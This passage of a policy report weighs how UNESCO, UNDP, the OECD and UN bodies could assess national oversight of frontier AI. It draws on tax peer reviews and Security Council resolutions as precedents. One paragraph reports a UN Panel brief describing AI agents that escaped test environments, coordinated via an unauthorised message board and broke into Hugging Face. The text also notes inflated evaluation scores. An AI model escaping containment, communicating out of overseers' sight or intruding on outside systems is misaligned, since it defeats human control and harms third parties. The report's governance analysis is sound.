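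The report criticised Chile's government for coordinating badly between ministries on the quality and sharing of data, having no policy on AI and the environment, and knowing little about how technology affects children, women and sexual minorities. Its recommendations included prioritising laws on data protection and cybersecurity, writing AI strategies for municipalities, retraining workers and creating a specialised body to oversee AI policy.

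In May 2024, Chile's government presented an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill that classifies AI systems by risk. indicelatam.cl reported that the policy included all the RAM's recommendations, and the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, called them invaluable. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, praised Chile as the first Latin American member to complete the assessment and act on it, according to Semanario Local.

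It is harder to say how much of this was due to UNESCO. The government already wanted to update its policy and used the RAM for that purpose. MinCiencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) also credits a committee of experts from universities and state agencies, who presumably contributed their own ideas. Congress passed a data protection law later in 2024, as the report had urged, but it had been debating the bill since 2017. The RAM probably improved the details of reforms that Chile would have attempted anyway.

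The policy is also a plan for the government, with little direct effect on companies. Chile approved its first version by decree in 2021, according to Diario Oficial (2025), the country's official gazette. MinCiencia later acknowledged that this version came without new rules or a dedicated institution to carry it out.

### India

India is a harder case because it has its own AI safety institute and a large data centre industry. UNESCO and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched the Indian report on February 16, 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

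The work took eighteen months. More than 600 people from government, companies, universities and civil society contributed through five regional consultations, according to UNESCO (2026). The team also read existing research, interviewed experts and held focus groups. The McGovern Foundation again gave financial support.

UNESCO's partners were closely involved in the policies under review. UNESCO developed the report with the IndiaAI Mission, the ministry's own programme for promoting AI, and Ikigai Law, an Indian technology law firm, helped prepare it. *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026), the Ikigai Law newsletter that announced this work, described the firm's month as "less about reacting to policy and more about shaping it". The firm may have been fair, but an assessor whose verdict affected chip exports could not use a drafter with an interest in the outcome. It is also unclear who had the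 final say over the text.

The report credits India with 16 percent of the world's AI talent and more than 86,000 AI patent filings since 2010. It praises progress on AI in Indian languages and on digital public services. Smaller cities lag in AI awareness and access to computing power, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness*.

The report describes India's AI regulation as a mix of general laws, standards for particular sectors and voluntary guidelines. Telecomlive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness* says the people consulted supported the government's preference for broad principles but wanted a clearer review of gaps in the law and better coordination with India's states. After eighteen months, the team therefore made a review of risks and laws the first of its eight recommendations, whereas an assessor of compliance would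 have had to find the gaps in India's laws itself.

The other recommendations include guidelines for developers, better access to data, and environmental planning for AI infrastructure. The report names the institutions responsible for carrying them out, so their progress could be checked later. The report does not appear to have changed any Indian law so far, although ten months is a short time for legislation.

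### Readiness without a pass mark

Judging whether a country complies with a standard requires a threshold, such as the number of late incident reports at which the country fails. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) has no thresholds. UNESCO states that it does not aim to rank countries, and each country's report describes strengths and gaps without a grade.

In Kenya, the assessment team counted nine data centres, most of them in Nairobi, and found that 17 percent of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44 percent in cities. UNESCO concluded that researchers outside the capital need affordable infrastructure nearby. An assessor applying the sample standard would instead have asked whether any of the nine sites held a frontier model's weights and who inspected them.

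*Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that Cambodia had no final AI strategy, institutions with fragmented roles, little modern data centre capacity and no representative in the bodies that write AI standards. The team had too little data to assess the economic dimension fully. These findings can help a donor decide where to spend money, but they would not help a foreign government judge whether Cambodia oversees AI well enough to receive advanced chips.

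UNESCO has hardly any leverage over the countries it assesses. A country that answered "no" to every question would get a report, a roadmap and an offer of help, possibly more help than a country that did well. Governments therefore have less reason to hide their weaknesses than they did under *Doing Business*, and Cambodia's report is fairly frank.

Governments still care about how they look, and they usually take part in the launch. Bahrain's digital government authority launched its report together with UNESCO, and the headline finding was praise for the kingdom's progress, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness*. El Salvador worked with UNESCO on its assessment through its national AI agency and set out its priorities in a new AI strategy, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Both governments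 may deserve the credit, but a reader can't easily tell because no common scale compares them with countries that received less flattering reports.

### The departure of the United States

The United States, which has the most advanced AI developers, will leave UNESCO on December 31, 2026. It gave notice in July 2025, and under UNESCO's constitution a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year. The State Department objected to UNESCO's social and cultural causes, its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member.

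The United States has left UNESCO twice before, at the end of 1984 and at the end of 2018, and rejoined both times. Before its latest return, in July 2023, the American official John Bass argued that the country could not compete with China while staying out of a body that sets standards for science and technology education. According to Mediabanco, a UNESCO official later counted the United States as the 194th country to adopt the Recommendation. But the United States never voted on the text, and it is unclear what its adoption would mean after it leaves.

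The American withdrawal should hurt UNESCO's budget less than it would have in the past. Azoulay put the American share at 8 percent of UNESCO's total resources when the withdrawal was announced. Most of the RAM's funding comes from elsewhere, and an American foundation can keep paying for assessments after the American government has left. But UNESCO still needs permanent staff to train national teams and check reports, and a smaller regular budget would make it harder to hire people who understand frontier models.

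The loss of universality is more serious. After December, UNESCO will still have nearly every country as a member, including China, but no developer state on the American side. The United States would be unlikely to accept a UNESCO team or entrust UNESCO with a club's standard. A club that included China but not the United States might find UNESCO more attractive, but its standard would not cover many of the leading developers.

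### A similar service from UNDP

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which runs development projects in poorer countries, also offers AI readiness assessments. It completed 26 AI Landscape Assessments between 2024 and 2026 and has 10 more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

UNDP also works at the request of governments, and its 2026 synthesis contains no ranking or overall scores. From a slightly different starting point, UNDP argues that once AI enters public systems through purchases, software suppliers and infrastructure, readiness is no longer just a matter of preparation, and assessing it becomes a way to see where risks and dependencies are emerging.

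That approach suits the user state rather well. Its hospitals may have bought software that runs on a foreign frontier model without any minister deciding that they should. An assessor could use a map of such purchases to work out which models the country needs to track. But UNDP would still have to ask the developer state whether anyone had tested those models.

UNESCO's and UNDP's services overlap. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) presents UNESCO's Recommendation as its framework. Answering two UN agencies about much the same subject is a burden for a small ministry, and a third questionnaire on frontier AI would add to it. But the overlap would also let an assessor compare two accounts of the same country and ask about any contradictions.

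### Turning the RAM into an audit

UNESCO could quite easily write the sample standard into the RAM as a sixth set of questions with exact criteria, but the rest of the procedure would need more work.

The national team would be the main problem in the developer state. UNESCO recommends including someone from the private sector, and in a country with one frontier developer that person might well come from the developer. The ministry that regulates the company would also be on the team, so both would be judging their own work. UNESCO would have to limit them to supplying evidence and leave the drafting to examiners from outside the country, who would have a right to see test reports and case files. It would also need people who can recognise a poor model test. The experts in its planned AI ethics network could help with questions of rights and discrimination, but they might not know how to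 judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

In the state that hosts data centres, examiners would have to inspect the sites' security rather than just count the sites, or at least read the national authority's inspection files. The government would probably refuse to let UNESCO publish those files in a report. UNESCO could publish the grade and keep the evidence secret, as the ITU does, but the readiness assessment would lose some of the openness that makes it useful to local universities and campaigners.

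The RAM would need the fewest changes to assess a user state. It already has questions on whether the government approves AI systems before buying them, whether it keeps a list of certified suppliers and whether certification is compulsory. UNESCO could add a question on whether public bodies may buy a model that no outsider has tested. The government could act on the answer without waiting for a foreign developer to cooperate.

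UNESCO would also need a timetable for assessments. India's took eighteen months, which is longer than the life of most frontier models, and a country can currently wait as long as it likes before a second assessment. Setting a fixed interval would require a decision by the General Conference, and obliging countries to admit examiners would probably require a convention.

UNESCO's convention against doping in sport is a useful precedent. The World Anti-Doping Agency, a private foundation funded jointly by governments and sports bodies, writes the World Anti-Doping Code. A private foundation cannot bind states, so UNESCO's members adopted a convention in 2005 in which governments commit to the code's principles. Nearly every country has joined the convention, and governments report on their compliance through a questionnaire. The United States ratified it in 2008 and remained a party while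 it was outside UNESCO. It could therefore join a similar convention on frontier AI even after its withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect in December 2026.

The comparison is limited because governments lose little by opposing drugs in sport, while a convention on frontier AI would place duties on very valuable companies. Athletes from a country that breaks the doping rules may also have to miss the Olympics or compete without their flag, but there is no international competition to exclude AI companies from.

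### Why governments accept the RAM

The first argument for leaving the RAM as it is is that it reaches many countries. Within about three years of the launch, UNESCO had more than 70 assessments under way, many more than the IMF's financial sector programme completes in that time. Governments let outsiders hold workshops about their failings because a bad result carries no penalty and may attract money. On this view, a pass mark would drive away the countries that most need help, and the rest would start to treat the questionnaire as an exam. The ITU's members took a similar position when they had it replace ranks with tiers.

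This argument is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it. Donors have also made the assessments free or cheap for governments, and many countries were already writing an AI strategy and had a use for a consultant. Nobody has offered governments a stricter assessment with the same funding to see how many would refuse. The IMF's compulsory financial stability assessments show that some governments will accept stricter terms.

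The states that have requested a RAM are also a poor guide to those that haven't. A government that asks for one is probably willing to change its policy, as Chile was. The sample standard would matter most in a state that has a frontier developer and would rather not be assessed, and such a state can simply decline a voluntary assessment.

UNESCO could keep the RAM voluntary and let another organisation carry out the audits. A user state could then prepare with UNESCO's help before the auditors arrived. But UNESCO publishes RAM reports, so the auditors could read them. If a country lost its supply of chips because of a frank admission in its RAM report, the next government to be assessed would be much more careful about what it told the consultant.

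## The OECD and its peer reviews

The OECD has 38 member countries, including the United States but not China or India, so it could not assess AI oversight worldwide through its membership alone. It is still a serious candidate because of its record in tax. Rich countries wrote a rule at the OECD on sharing tax information, and nearly every government now accepts that rule and lets foreign officials check its compliance.

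The OECD's usual method is peer review, in which officials from other states assess a country with help from a permanent secretariat. These officials often do the same job at home, so they know where to look for problems. But they also answer to governments that have their own reasons to be lenient or harsh.

### How a rich countries' tax rule spread

The standard on exchange of information on request concerns money hidden abroad. If the French tax authority suspects that a resident has an undeclared account in Bermuda, it can ask Bermuda who owns the account and how much is in it. Bermuda has to answer, even if its own law protects bank secrecy and it has no use for the information itself.

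The OECD began its campaign against tax havens by threatening them with sanctions. In 2000 it published a list of 35 havens, mostly small islands that had no part in drafting the criteria. Luxembourg and Switzerland, two OECD members with strict bank secrecy, had refused to endorse the campaign and were not on the list. In 2001 the Bush administration withdrew its support for most of the campaign but still backed the exchange of information. OECD members then worked with eleven offshore centres, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, to draft a model agreement on information exchange, which they published in 2002.

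Progress was slow until the financial crisis. In April 2009 the G20's leaders threatened sanctions against uncooperative tax havens, and on the same day the OECD published a list of which governments had signed enough agreements. That September, governments meeting in Mexico rebuilt a loose OECD discussion group as the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes. Any country or territory could join if it accepted the standard, agreed to a review and paid a share of the costs. Members take part on an equal footing, so Bermuda has the same formal say as Germany, even over reports on each other. The OECD still provides the secretariat.

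The newcomers could help run the reviews and later revise the criteria, but they first had to accept the basic rule. Some governments still resent the OECD's role in tax. African states led a successful push at the UN General Assembly for a separate UN tax convention, and the United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025.

The Forum now has 173 members, including the United States and China, according to the OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026). It also monitors three non-members that it considers relevant to the standard. If it ignored non-members, people could move hidden money to a financial centre that had not joined. Developers could similarly move model weights to an unreviewed data centre.

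### From the terms of reference to a rating

The reviewers work from terms of reference that divide the standard into ten elements. Some cover whether information exists, such as records of who really owns a company. Others cover whether the tax authority can obtain that information and whether it reaches the country that asked for it. A country should answer a request within 90 days, or at least report on its progress by then.

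A review can have two phases. Phase 1 covers the law, and Phase 2, up to four years later, covers what the authorities do in practice. Countries with enough experience go through both at once. In April 2026 the Forum published only Phase 1 reports on Guinea, Montserrat and Niue because the three had handled so few requests, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026).

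Two assessors, usually tax officials from other members, work with someone from the secretariat. The country answers a long questionnaire, and governments that have exchanged information with it report on their experience. The team normally visits the country, then drafts a report that the country can comment on. The Peer Review and Monitoring Group, a committee of members, debates and approves the draft, and all members then adopt it. The reviewed country can argue against the text but cannot block it alone.

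The Forum gives each element, and the country as a whole, one of four ratings from compliant to non-compliant. Since 2016 the Forum has fully reviewed 135 jurisdictions. It rated 91 percent of them compliant or largely compliant, 6 percent partially compliant and 3 percent non-compliant, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026).

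A country can be rated "largely compliant" despite several shortcomings. Tanzania received that rating in July 2026 although its definition of a company's real owner had gaps, its supervision of ownership records needed improvement and it had exchanged little information with other countries. The high overall pass rate could reflect twenty years of pressure, lenient reviewers or both.

Peer reviewers have sometimes been tougher, including on OECD members. Four jurisdictions failed in the first set of ratings in 2013, including Cyprus and Luxembourg (International Tax Review, *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum*). Luxembourg changed its laws and practice, and the Forum rated it largely compliant two years later.

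### Follow-up without a visit

Until 2023, countries reported every year on what they had done about the Forum's recommendations. A stricter procedure began in 2025 with a first round of self-assessments, which all 82 invited jurisdictions completed. The secretariat compared their answers with reports from partner governments and took the difficult cases to a panel of 11 experts. According to the OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026), 53 members sent in more than 800 reports on their partners, and in 70 percent of the reports analysed so far, the member was satisfied.

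By June 2026 the Forum had finished reviewing 39 jurisdictions and checked 217 recommendations, nearly two-thirds of them about practice. It issued 23 new recommendations, and in most of them it asked a country that had fixed its law to show that the new law worked. This is the step a government could most easily skip under the ITU's cybersecurity index. France and Ireland each received a new recommendation after partners raised problems.

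The Forum can lower the rating of a country that persistently fails to improve, but it has not yet done so under this procedure. A country that wants a better rating needs another in-depth review, normally with a visit. The Forum is nearly universal, but it has excluded Russia from the monitoring, which leaves a large gap in coverage.

The procedure is slow for a desk review, and its pace suits tax law better than frontier AI. Partners began sending reports in November 2024, and 41 jurisdictions in the first group were still waiting for results in June 2026.

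### What a poor rating costs

The Forum cannot fine anyone, but other institutions penalize countries that it rates poorly. The European Union adopted a list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions in December 2017 and normally expects a country to be rated at least "largely compliant" by the Forum. EU governments can refuse tax deductions for payments to a listed country or impose extra taxes on them, and the EU restricts how its development money is used there. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, limits investments routed through countries with poor ratings.

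Namibia shows how this can lead a country to join the Forum. It was on the first EU list, partly because it was not a member. It promised reforms, joined in 2019, began exchanging information in 2022 and was rated largely compliant in 2026. Namibia might have joined eventually without the list, but the timing suggests that the EU got it to join sooner.

The Forum also assisted 111 jurisdictions and trained 20,062 officials in 2025, according to RegFollower. Compliance benefits poorer members directly, because they gain information they can use to collect more tax.

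Powerful states escape most of the pressure. The EU applies its list only to countries outside the EU, so it could not list Luxembourg. It has never listed the United States either, although the country declined to join a newer standard under which countries exchange bank data automatically every year. Instead, under a 2010 law, the United States imposes a 30 percent tax on certain American payments to foreign banks that don't report their American customers. This is an uncomfortable precedent for frontier AI, because the country with the largest market got the information it wanted without accepting the common rule.

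The OECD has spread another club rule besides the one on tax information. OECD and G20 countries agreed that tax authorities should tell one another about private rulings they give to companies, and many other governments later signed up. In the ninth annual review, 113 jurisdictions were fully in line with the rule and another 26 received recommendations, according to Transfer Pricing News' *OECD publishes peer review reports on harmful tax practices*.

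### The AI Principles and the index built on them

The OECD also wrote the first intergovernmental text on AI, a recommendation usually called the AI Principles, which its members adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) counts all 38 members and eight other countries as adherents. The principles are a political commitment with no legal force. They were the basis for a 2019 G20 text, so China, which is in the G20 but not the OECD, has endorsed a version of them.

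Five of the ten principles describe what trustworthy AI should be like, and the other five are recommendations to governments. Under the updated safety principle, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. That comes close to the sample standard's third requirement, but it gives no public authority the power to stop a release.

On February 19, 2026, the OECD published the OECD.AI Index, which measures how far countries have followed its advice to governments on AI. The index has five components: investment in research, the infrastructure and data that AI needs, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. It uses 28 indicators (OECD, 2026). The OECD estimates missing values, converts the indicators to a common scale, weights them and adds them up. An expert group met eight times over two years to advise on the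 design.

The index covers only OECD members so far, though the OECD wants to add other adherents as data become available. The first results, for 2023 and 2024, differed widely between countries and between components, according to Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. The OECD does not intend the results as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and it warns that changes in indicators and data can affect scores from year to year.

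The index therefore has the same limits as the IMF's for judging compliance with the sample standard. A country could raise its score by funding research and training workers while requiring nothing of its frontier developers.

The OECD also has an AI Policy Toolkit for governments. Officials choose a policy area and answer questions, and the toolkit marks each policy option as in place, partly in place or missing, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. OECD staff have tested it with governments in Southeast Asia, none of which are OECD members. Like UNESCO's readiness assessment, it helps a government find gaps and does not produce a verdict for others to use.

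### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The OECD's work on the most advanced AI systems deals with companies. The G7's Hiroshima Process included a code of conduct for their developers, and the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply it, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025. A company answers questions on seven themes, including how it identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. A simpler second version appeared in May 2026, partly to attract smaller firms. It combines checkboxes with written answers, so readers can compare companies more easily.

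By the end of November 2026, organisations had filed 60 reports, 25 in the first round and 35 under the new version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds. So did Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which suggests that the OECD defines participation broadly. No Chinese organisation has filed. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). One of them, the French developer Mistral AI, had not filed by the end of November.

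The OECD does not check the reports before publication or certify that a company follows the code, so a developer could describe excellent tests that it never ran. The reports would still help someone assessing governments, who could ask a national authority whether it had read a domestic developer's report and verified any part of it.

In July 2026, the OECD's website also published a guest article by the consultant Lee Tiedrich, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. It argues that present evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. Models sometimes get inflated scores, and test conditions can differ from those in real use. The proposed remedies include balancing standard and customised tests, and testing systems throughout their lives, according to Analysis Group's *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026). The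 article is Tiedrich's opinion and does not commit the OECD to anything. If Tiedrich is right about the gap, reviewers could confirm that a government requires outside tests and still learn little about how safe the models are.

### An ordinary OECD review of American AI oversight

Most OECD peer reviews take place inside a committee of member countries, without the Forum's special arrangements. If the digital policy committee decided to review how the United States oversees frontier AI, it would first agree on the scope and choose two countries as examiners, perhaps Canada and Japan. The secretariat would then send the US government a questionnaire and collect public documents.

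Next, the examiners and secretariat staff would visit. They would meet federal officials, and probably also officials from California and New York, since the main laws are state laws. They would want to talk to developers and critics too, but the reviewed government usually helps arrange the programme. The secretariat would then write a draft and let the American government correct errors, though governments also use this stage to argue about tone.

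The committee would spend much of a day on the draft. Canada and Japan would open the questioning, and American officials would reply. OECD committees normally adopt reports by consensus, and the country under review has to agree too. The United States could therefore withhold its agreement until the others softened a sentence about, say, the lack of a federal power to stop a model's release. The OECD would publish the report later, and a year or two after that the United States might tell the committee what it had done in response.

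The consensus requirement is the easiest of these problems to fix. The tax Forum does not let a single country block a report, and the OECD's working group on bribery has a similar rule. An AI committee could adopt such a rule if its members agreed.

The examiners' own interests are harder to remove. Canada and Japan might be lenient with the United States because they would expect an American examiner at their own reviews before long, or because they depend on American models and chips. The tax reviews have the same weakness, but the Forum can choose assessors from over 170 members, and partners' reports supply evidence that two friendly assessors cannot easily ignore. Sufficiently independent examiners would be harder to find among the OECD's 38 members, most of which are American allies.

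China is not an OECD member, so its officials would have no duty to answer reviewers' questions and no part in adopting the report. The OECD could still describe Chinese rules from public sources. American officials would also have a good reason to refuse a frank review of their own laws if their main competitor did not have to undergo one. The OECD could invite China to take part in the committee's work, as it does with other non-members, but that would give China far less than the equal standing it has in the tax Forum.

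### Mandate, skills and leverage

The OECD probably has a wider mandate for this work than the other candidates examined so far. Its 1960 founding convention gives it broad economic aims, and its members have already adopted a recommendation that covers AI safety and assigned a committee to follow it up. They could create an AI forum through a decision of the OECD's governing council, as they did for tax. All members would have to agree, so the United States could block it. President Trump declared on taking office in January 2025 that the OECD's global deal on company taxes had no force in the United States, which is a bad sign for any new OECD commitment.

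OECD staff know AI policy well. They track computing capacity and investment, and they have drawn up a common format for reporting AI incidents that could be a starting point for the sample standard's second requirement. They counted an average of 324 incidents and hazards a month in news reports in 2025, up from 92 in 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). But news reports mostly cover incidents that are already public, and more coverage may explain part of the rise.

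The OECD has less experience of judging frontier models. It published trial indicators that compare AI with human abilities, but it finalised the ratings in November 2024 (OECD, 2025), so they are two years old. As with the IMF, AI safety institutes would have to supply the people who could recognise a poor safety test.

The OECD has some leverage over countries that want to join. Indonesia and Thailand, for example, have to show its committees how their laws and policies compare with OECD standards, and existing members decide whether they have done enough. That gives a candidate a strong reason to act on a critical review, at least until it is admitted. Members face little more than embarrassment for ignoring one, and the OECD lacks this leverage over China, which is not trying to join.

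### The sample standard in a tax-style review

An AI forum built like the tax Forum would turn the four sample requirements into terms of reference and divide each review into Phase 1, on law, and Phase 2, on practice. The developer state has a statute on every subject, so it would do well in Phase 1. In Phase 2, two assessors from other countries' AI safety institutes would visit the authority, read its incident log and find that 14 of 20 reports had arrived on time. The tax ratings do not follow a formula, so the committee would have to decide whether 70 percent on time counted as largely or partially compliant.

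Reports from partners would be the most useful addition. In tax, the country that asked for information knows whether it received an answer. For AI, the user state would know of incidents in its own banks and hospitals, and the assessors could ask why any were missing from the developer state's log. The World Bank, ITU and UNESCO questionnaires don't provide this kind of check.

Partners could say much less about the other requirements:

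| Requirement | What the assessors could read | What partner governments could add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Testers' contracts and findings, if the state shows them | Results from any institute that tested the same model |
| Incident reports within 15 days | The authority's log and its dates | Incidents in their own territory that the log leaves out |
| Authority able to stop a release | The statute and any past cases | Whether the authority acted on their warnings |
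| Security of data centres with weights | Inspection files | Very little, unless their own companies rent the site |

In the data-centre state, the assessors would find the security rules still in draft and recommend that parliament pass them. Monitoring would continue until an authority had applied the rules at every site. If the state refused to join the forum, members could still review it, as the tax Forum does with relevant non-members, but the report would contain little detail without inspection files.

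The user state might have a sound law and no incident reports, either because nothing had gone wrong or because foreign developers had ignored the law. The tax Forum's approach to Guinea would suit such a state. Reviewers would assess the law now and practice once there was some to examine. They should also look at whether the developer state helped the user state get answers.

Governments would need to agree on a text before any of this could begin. When the tax Forum started its reviews, it had a seven-year-old model agreement and a good deal of experience using it. The AI Principles are too general to grade a country against, and the Hiroshima code is for companies. Neither specifies what powers a national authority must have.

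The forum would also have to give China and other non-members the same rights as OECD countries from the start, including a share in choosing assessors and approving reports. China accepted a tax body with an OECD secretariat, where it wanted information about its own citizens' money. In AI, it might want information about incidents with American models, but it would have to let foreign officials examine how it supervises Chinese developers. The United States would likewise have to let a committee that included a Chinese official examine how it supervises American developers.

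There are currently too few assessors. Almost every country has tax officials who have handled foreign requests, but many of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied have no body that evaluates AI. The forum could train more people, but for the first few years it would have to rely on a handful of institutes that are mostly in rich countries and that, in some cases, work closely with the developers.

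Finally, somebody would have to attach consequences to a poor rating. The countries that sell advanced chips could require a good rating from any state that wants to host large data centres, which would probably be enough to influence the data-centre state. Pressure on the developer state would have to come from its customers. The EU, for instance, could require extra tests before models from poorly rated countries are sold in Europe. American companies would have reason to care about access to that market, but the Trump administration has already threatened tariffs over European rules for technology companies, and European governments would have to decide whether acting on a rating was worth the risk of tariffs.

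## The United Nations' own bodies

The IMF, the ITU and UNESCO each work under a treaty that limits them to one field, but the United Nations itself has 193 members and no such limit. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer the WHO's question about nuclear weapons, but on the same day it answered a very similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose competence is general. A UN organ could therefore easily argue that overseeing frontier AI is within its remit.

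The UN General Assembly can recommend policies and create new bodies, while the Security Council can give orders to every member state. The Human Rights Council reviews countries' human rights records, and nearly every government has accepted this review.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions do not require governments to change anything at home. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can have the same nationality.

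The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It writes an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs on single subjects. Governments approve the wording of the UN climate panel's summaries, but not the wording of this Panel's report. This protects the Panel from pressure, but it also means no government has committed itself to the Panel's conclusions.

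The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly two-day meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners compare experience and discuss how to cooperate. Two co-chairs then write a summary, so delegations do not have to agree on a text.

The United States objected even to these modest tasks. When the Assembly chose the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach.

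The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led its work on safe and secure AI, counted 170 countries at the meeting. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the Panel presented a preliminary report with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to children and women, and damage to democratic institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI, a network for building AI skills and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. None of these covers how a government should supervise a frontier developer.

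The Panel came closer to that subject in September, with a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel can evidently write about a named company within two months of an incident, but it cannot demand the company's logs, and its mandate does not cover judging whether the American authorities responded well.

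The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, after Guterres has left office. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay say the Panel's evidence still has no formal route into the diplomats' discussions, and they want one before the meeting. They also want the UN to draw up a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD's AI Principles and the G7's Hiroshima code. That would bring rules from small groups of rich countries before all UN members. After the meeting, the co-chairs are to consult governments on priorities for AI governance, and the results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies.

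The Assembly did not ask either body to examine individual states, so neither does. The Panel summarises research, and little research exists on how well any one country's AI authority does its job. At the Dialogue, a minister can praise the national law without anyone checking the claims. The European Union's Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), welcomed the Panel as a source of facts for policymakers but did not call for it to judge their policies.

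The Assembly could widen the Panel's mandate by a vote that the United States cannot veto. Some of the Panel's members would recognise a poor safety test, which gives the Panel an advantage over the staff of the IMF or the ITU. But 40 people with other jobs cannot visit 193 countries, and the Assembly could not oblige a government to let them in. It also has no loans to offer or penalties to impose, so its only leverage would be publicity.

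### Terrorism laws in every country

The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can bind every state, but Article 39 requires it to find a threat to the peace first. For decades it used this power mainly on particular countries and conflicts, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it used it to write general rules. Resolution 1373, which passed unanimously that month, required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter.

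The Council set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all its members, and gave governments 90 days to report to it. Every UN member had sent at least one report by mid-2003. But in later rounds, the Committee kept sending follow-up questions, many answers came late, and small countries complained that they had too few officials to keep answering.

In 2004 the Council therefore created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, a permanent staff of experts who survey each country's laws and institutions, using its reports and other sources, and ask the government to correct the survey. The Committee also chooses countries to visit. A team from the directorate, often joined by specialists from bodies such as Interpol, meets ministries, police, prosecutors and border officials. The team then drafts recommendations, which the Committee approves and sends to the government.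 The directorate has visited well over 100 states.

This is the UN procedure closest to what an assessor of AI oversight would do. The experts look at practice as well as statutes, and they visit countries that would never borrow from the IMF. But they need the state's consent to visit, and most of their reports stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. The Committee does not impose sanctions, and the Council has never punished a state merely for failing to carry out resolution 1373.

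The resolution also did not define terrorism. Some governments wrote laws broad enough to use against journalists and political opponents, and could say the Council had told them to legislate. A Council text on AI that left "serious incident" or "dangerous model" undefined would carry a similar risk. A government could, for example, call a foreign chatbot unsafe because it answers questions about the ruling party.

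The Council's members also agree less readily about terrorism than they did in 2001. At a meeting in September 2026 to mark 25 years since the 9/11 attacks, they were due to adopt their first joint statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had been tense, partly over which groups to name and how to describe new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### A matrix for weapons of mass destruction

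Resolution 1540 of April 2004 is probably the better model for frontier AI, because it deals with dangerous technology in private hands. It requires every state to ban terrorists and other non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for related materials, protect them physically, and control their export.

President George W. Bush called for what became Security Council Resolution 1540 in September 2003, and the five permanent members negotiated for months before showing a draft to the ten elected members. Other governments objected that 15 states were legislating for the whole world. The Council still adopted the resolution unanimously, and in 2022 it extended the mandate of the resolution's oversight committee until 2032.

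States had six months to send a first report. After two years 129 had done so, and by 2022 the number had reached 185 of 193. This number is a poor measure of the reports' quality, since a short letter can count as a report.

The committee's experts put the information into a matrix with more than 300 boxes for each country. A row might cover the physical protection of biological materials, with one set of columns for whether a law exists and another for penalties and enforcement. The experts draft the entries from the national report and public sources, and the government can comment before the committee approves them. Governments mostly agree to publication.

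The matrix has a similar weakness to the ITU's cybersecurity index. A cross under enforcement can mean only that the statute contains a penalty, even if no court has ever applied it. The committee warns that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance. The committee has at most nine experts for the entire world, and they visit a country only when invited. The United States was the first to invite them, in 2011, which shows that a state with a lot of sensitive technology will sometimes accept a visit, although the United States chose what the experts saw.

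Resolution 1540 might already require countries to secure some model weights. Its definition of related materials includes technology on a country's own control lists that someone could use to design these weapons. If a government put the weights of a model with strong biological skills on such a list, the duty to protect related materials could arguably apply to them. The United States adopted export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would drop them. The resolution would not cover loss of control over a model, since it concerns what people do with weapons.

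### A club's rules in a Council resolution

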